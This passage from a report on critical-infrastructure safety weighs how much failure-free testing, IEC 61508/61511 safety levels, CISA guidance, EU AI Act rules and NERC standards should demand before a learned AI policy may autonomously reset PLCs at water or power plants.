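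Suppose a policy completes n trials without doing harm. If the true chance of harm in each trial is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would still have a 5 per cent chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A utility therefore needs about 3,000 harmless trials to show that fewer than one reset in 1,000 does harm. If one trial does harm, the utility needs about 4,700 trials in total, and if two do, about 6,300.

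Le and Stadler ran each learned policy for 60 episodes on their emulated plant, 20 against each of three attackers. They measured costs and did not count harmful actions, so the study can supply only a hypothetical upper bound on the share of episodes with a harmful action. If there had been no harmful actions, that bound would be about 5 per cent across all 60 episodes and about 14 per cent for each attacker separately.

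Making the trials representative is much harder than running enough of them. At 50 minutes each, 3,000 episodes would take 104 days on one emulated plant, or less than 11 days on ten copies. But if those episodes consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the scenario, the utility has learned little more than it would from 30 trials. The bound is then close to 10 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent.

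Retraining a policy makes the evidence for it out of date. For a policy that changes twice a week, as the one in Jiangsu did, engineers would need about 30 emulated plants running day and night to complete 3,000 episodes for each version before the next one arrived. They could reuse some evidence if they showed that the new version behaves like the old one in most situations, but showing this would also require evidence. Freezing the policy for a year is simpler but slows the response to new kinds of attack.

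An adaptive attacker is a more serious problem because the formula assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the trials. Suppose a policy fails in one situation in 10,000, and an intruder learns to recreate that situation. The policy will then fail in nearly every attack by this intruder, although it would probably have passed 3,000 random trials. Testers can find some of these weak points by searching for them, but a search that finds none does not establish a failure rate. A utility therefore needs a limit on harm that an intruder can provoke, and that limit must hold whatever action the policy selects.

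### Failure targets for safety equipment

Engineers already have numerical targets for equipment that protects people from dangerous machinery and processes. The international standard IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for electronic safety systems. It has one scale for functions that a plant needs no more than once a year, and another for functions that it needs more often or all the time. The table adds how much failure-free testing the 3/n rule would require to demonstrate each target:

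| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Clean trials | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | 30 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | Below 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

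A recovery policy can fail by doing nothing during an attack or by taking a harmful action that wasn't warranted. The hourly scale suits unwarranted actions better, because the policy makes a decision every 30 seconds and any of them could be a harmful reset. One harmful reset in a century, or about one in 880,000 hours, would meet level 1, but one every two years, or about one in 17,500 hours, would not meet any level.

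Demonstrating level 2 by running a device would take 340 years, so manufacturers rely on other evidence. For hardware, engineers combine the known failure rates of the parts. For software, the standard prescribes methods of specification, design, review and testing, with stricter demands at higher levels. Neural networks fit these methods badly because reviewers cannot trace each requirement to a part of the program. The 2010 edition lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" from level 2 upwards, so anyone who uses it at those levels has to justify the choice.

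A utility can avoid much of this burden by not relying on the policy for safety. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, lets engineers treat a mistake by the ordinary control system as an event that a separate protection system has to handle. Engineers may not assume fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours unless the control system itself meets the safety standard.

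At the water plant, this means accepting that the policy might order a dangerous reset once every two years. If an independent float switch and upstream valve meet level 2, they fail less than one time in 100, so an overflow should happen less than once in 200 years. The calculation covers only overflow, because closing the valve does not help customers who lose their supply. It also assumes that failures are accidental, so it does not apply if an intruder can reach the valve.

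### The December 2025 guidance

The joint principles that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025 are the most specific official advice on AI in operational technology. The agencies advise owners to "limit" active control by AI without a human in the loop, but do not call for a ban. They cite safety and latency. Although speed is the usual argument for autonomy, their concern is that AI may be too slow for the strict timing of some control loops.

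For AI that changes control logic, the agencies suggest requiring a person to step in at certain points, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. This is closer to an escalation rule than to human approval of every action. The agencies are stricter about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. A language-model agent that read logs, chose which PLCs to reset and wrote the commands would therefore have to meet a stricter standard than a small trained policy.

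Several recommendations correspond to parts of a safety case:

- Owners should first ask whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.
- Testing should begin on dedicated test infrastructure, move to realistic equipment with hardware in the loop, and reach the working plant only after that.
- Owners should know in which states the AI fails, and how its false positives compare with the number of real events.
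- They should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems.
- Logs should record the AI's actions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from an operator's.

The agencies' guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for any of these, so a utility has to decide for itself, for example, how many false resets a month should switch the policy off. The agencies also acknowledge that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires, and that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for office IT.

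### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates legal duties, mainly for "high-risk" systems. Under critical infrastructure, Annex III lists AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include factories, but AI built into regulated products can qualify as high-risk under a separate rule.

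Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system in a safe state. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the context and the system's degree of autonomy.

None of this requires a human to approve an action in advance. The act requires such approval only for remote biometric identification, where in most cases nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The lack of a similar clause for infrastructure suggests that an unattended reset can be lawful. The provider would still have to show that an operator could stop the policy safely, which is difficult if stopping it halfway leaves a PLC without a program.

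These duties do not apply yet. The rules for Annex III systems were originally due in August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *AI Act*, an implementation timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026. Providers can normally show compliance by following harmonised standards, but by October only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. By August 2027, each member state must also have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI before it goes on the market. A utility could use one to gather some of the missing evidence.

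### Whether recovery agents count as cybersecurity tools

Recital 55 of the EU AI Act excludes components used solely for cybersecurity from the act's high-risk entry for critical infrastructure. Whether this exempts recovery agents from the high-risk rules depends on what they can do to the plant.

The European Commission explains the exclusion in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for comment in May. One example of an excluded tool is a decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time, so automatic action alone does not make a tool high-risk. Another is software that monitors a grid's communication networks and alerts security staff. The Commission notes that this software operates independently of the systems that control the physical grid.

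A policy that resets PLCs is not independent in this way, because it interrupts equipment that controls water or power, and a mistake can flood a pump room. The EU AI Act counts a component as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the second criterion can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, narrowed the definition for systems that only assist users or improve efficiency, but kept the second criterion.

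A supplier could still argue that its product falls outside the rules. The draft guidelines exclude components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and an intruder is a third party. Under the guidelines, assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The operator of a plant with an independent float switch and valve might therefore argue that its policy is not a safety component, even though the policy can reset the same PLC as in a plant without them.

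A policy that may reset PLCs or switch grid equipment probably falls within the entry, because a mistake could be physically dangerous even if the policy's purpose is purely defensive. A policy that only isolates office computers probably falls outside it. Both classifications are uncertain because the guidelines are still a draft and, as the Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

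The draft's infrastructure entry applies only to operators that a member state has formally designated as critical, so the same policy could be high-risk at a city's waterworks and unregulated at a village's. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human approver, because the classification depends on the system's intended purpose.

The draft is less consistent about AI that only gives advice. It excludes software that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage from the entry, partly because the software does not act by itself, but it includes anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns. A utility that starts with an advisory policy and later lets it act should therefore have the classification rechecked at that step.

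### Automatic schemes on North American grids

NERC's standard for remedial action schemes, PRC-012-2, requires the grid to remain stable if a malfunction in one component sets off a scheme needlessly. There must be no cascade, and line loads and voltages must stay within their limits. The scheme must also still protect the grid when needed if one component fails. The standard exempts a scheme from both requirements if it could not cause a cascade or similar instability in either case, and calls such schemes "limited impact".

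This approach limits the consequences of a needless action instead of its probability. Engineers could apply it to a learned policy by simulating the worst action that its limits permit, at the worst moment. If the grid would withstand a needless 200-megawatt cut, engineers do not need 3,000 trials to rule out a resulting cascade, though the affected customers would still lose power. Because a policy can order several actions in a row, the simulation would have to cover the worst permitted sequence. Its reliability would also depend on the accuracy of the grid model. For example, South Australia's wind farms would have passed such a test on the models used before the 2016 blackout.

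It is unclear whether a learned recovery policy would count as a remedial action scheme. NERC's definition refers to schemes that detect predetermined conditions, whereas a trained policy acts on conditions it has learned. The definition also excludes automatic sequences that a system operator starts manually, so a recovery sequence behind an approval gate could avoid the review for remedial action schemes, while the same sequence without a gate might need it. A utility would have to settle the question with its reliability coordinator before relying on either reading.

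NERC has also released a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, according to the American Public Power Association. The paper cites the growing complexity of the power system and the large number of new products. It does not bind utilities, and there seems to be no NERC reliability standard specifically for AI that controls equipment. NERC's standards do not cover water plants or factories.

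### The test that human operators never took

An advocate of autonomy can object that nobody requires human operators to complete 3,000 clean trials before their first shift, even though people miss attacks, approve bad advice and restart plants too early. A utility that demands near-perfect evidence for the policy but none for the operator it would replace may keep the operator even when the policy is safer.

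Operators face a different kind of test. Grid operators in North America need a certificate, which they maintain through training. Researchers at PNNL, a US national laboratory, measured the situation awareness of operators from four utilities by questioning them at intervals during simulator exercises. Such tests show whether a person understands what is happening on the grid, but they involve far too few incidents to show an error rate below one in 1,000.

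When safety engineers calculate how much protection a process needs, they commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to one alarm in ten, even with clear instructions and enough time. They therefore give operators little credit, no more than the policy would get, and rely on other equipment for the rest of the protection. A policy could earn the same credit for responding to real attacks after about 30 trials without a failure, if the trials were representative.

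A policy that decides every 30 seconds has many more opportunities than an operator to take unwarranted actions. Copies of one policy at 30 plants could also make the same mistake at once, which 30 operators are unlikely to do.

The policy should be judged against the operators it would replace, not against perfection, so the number of trials it needs depends on how often those operators cause harm. If they did harm in 5 per cent of staged incidents, 60 trials without harm would be enough to show that the policy was no worse. If they did harm in one incident in 1,000, it would take 3,000. There seem to be no published figures for operators who decide on recovery actions during a cyberattack, so a utility that wants to automate a reset should test its own staff on the same staged incidents as the policy.
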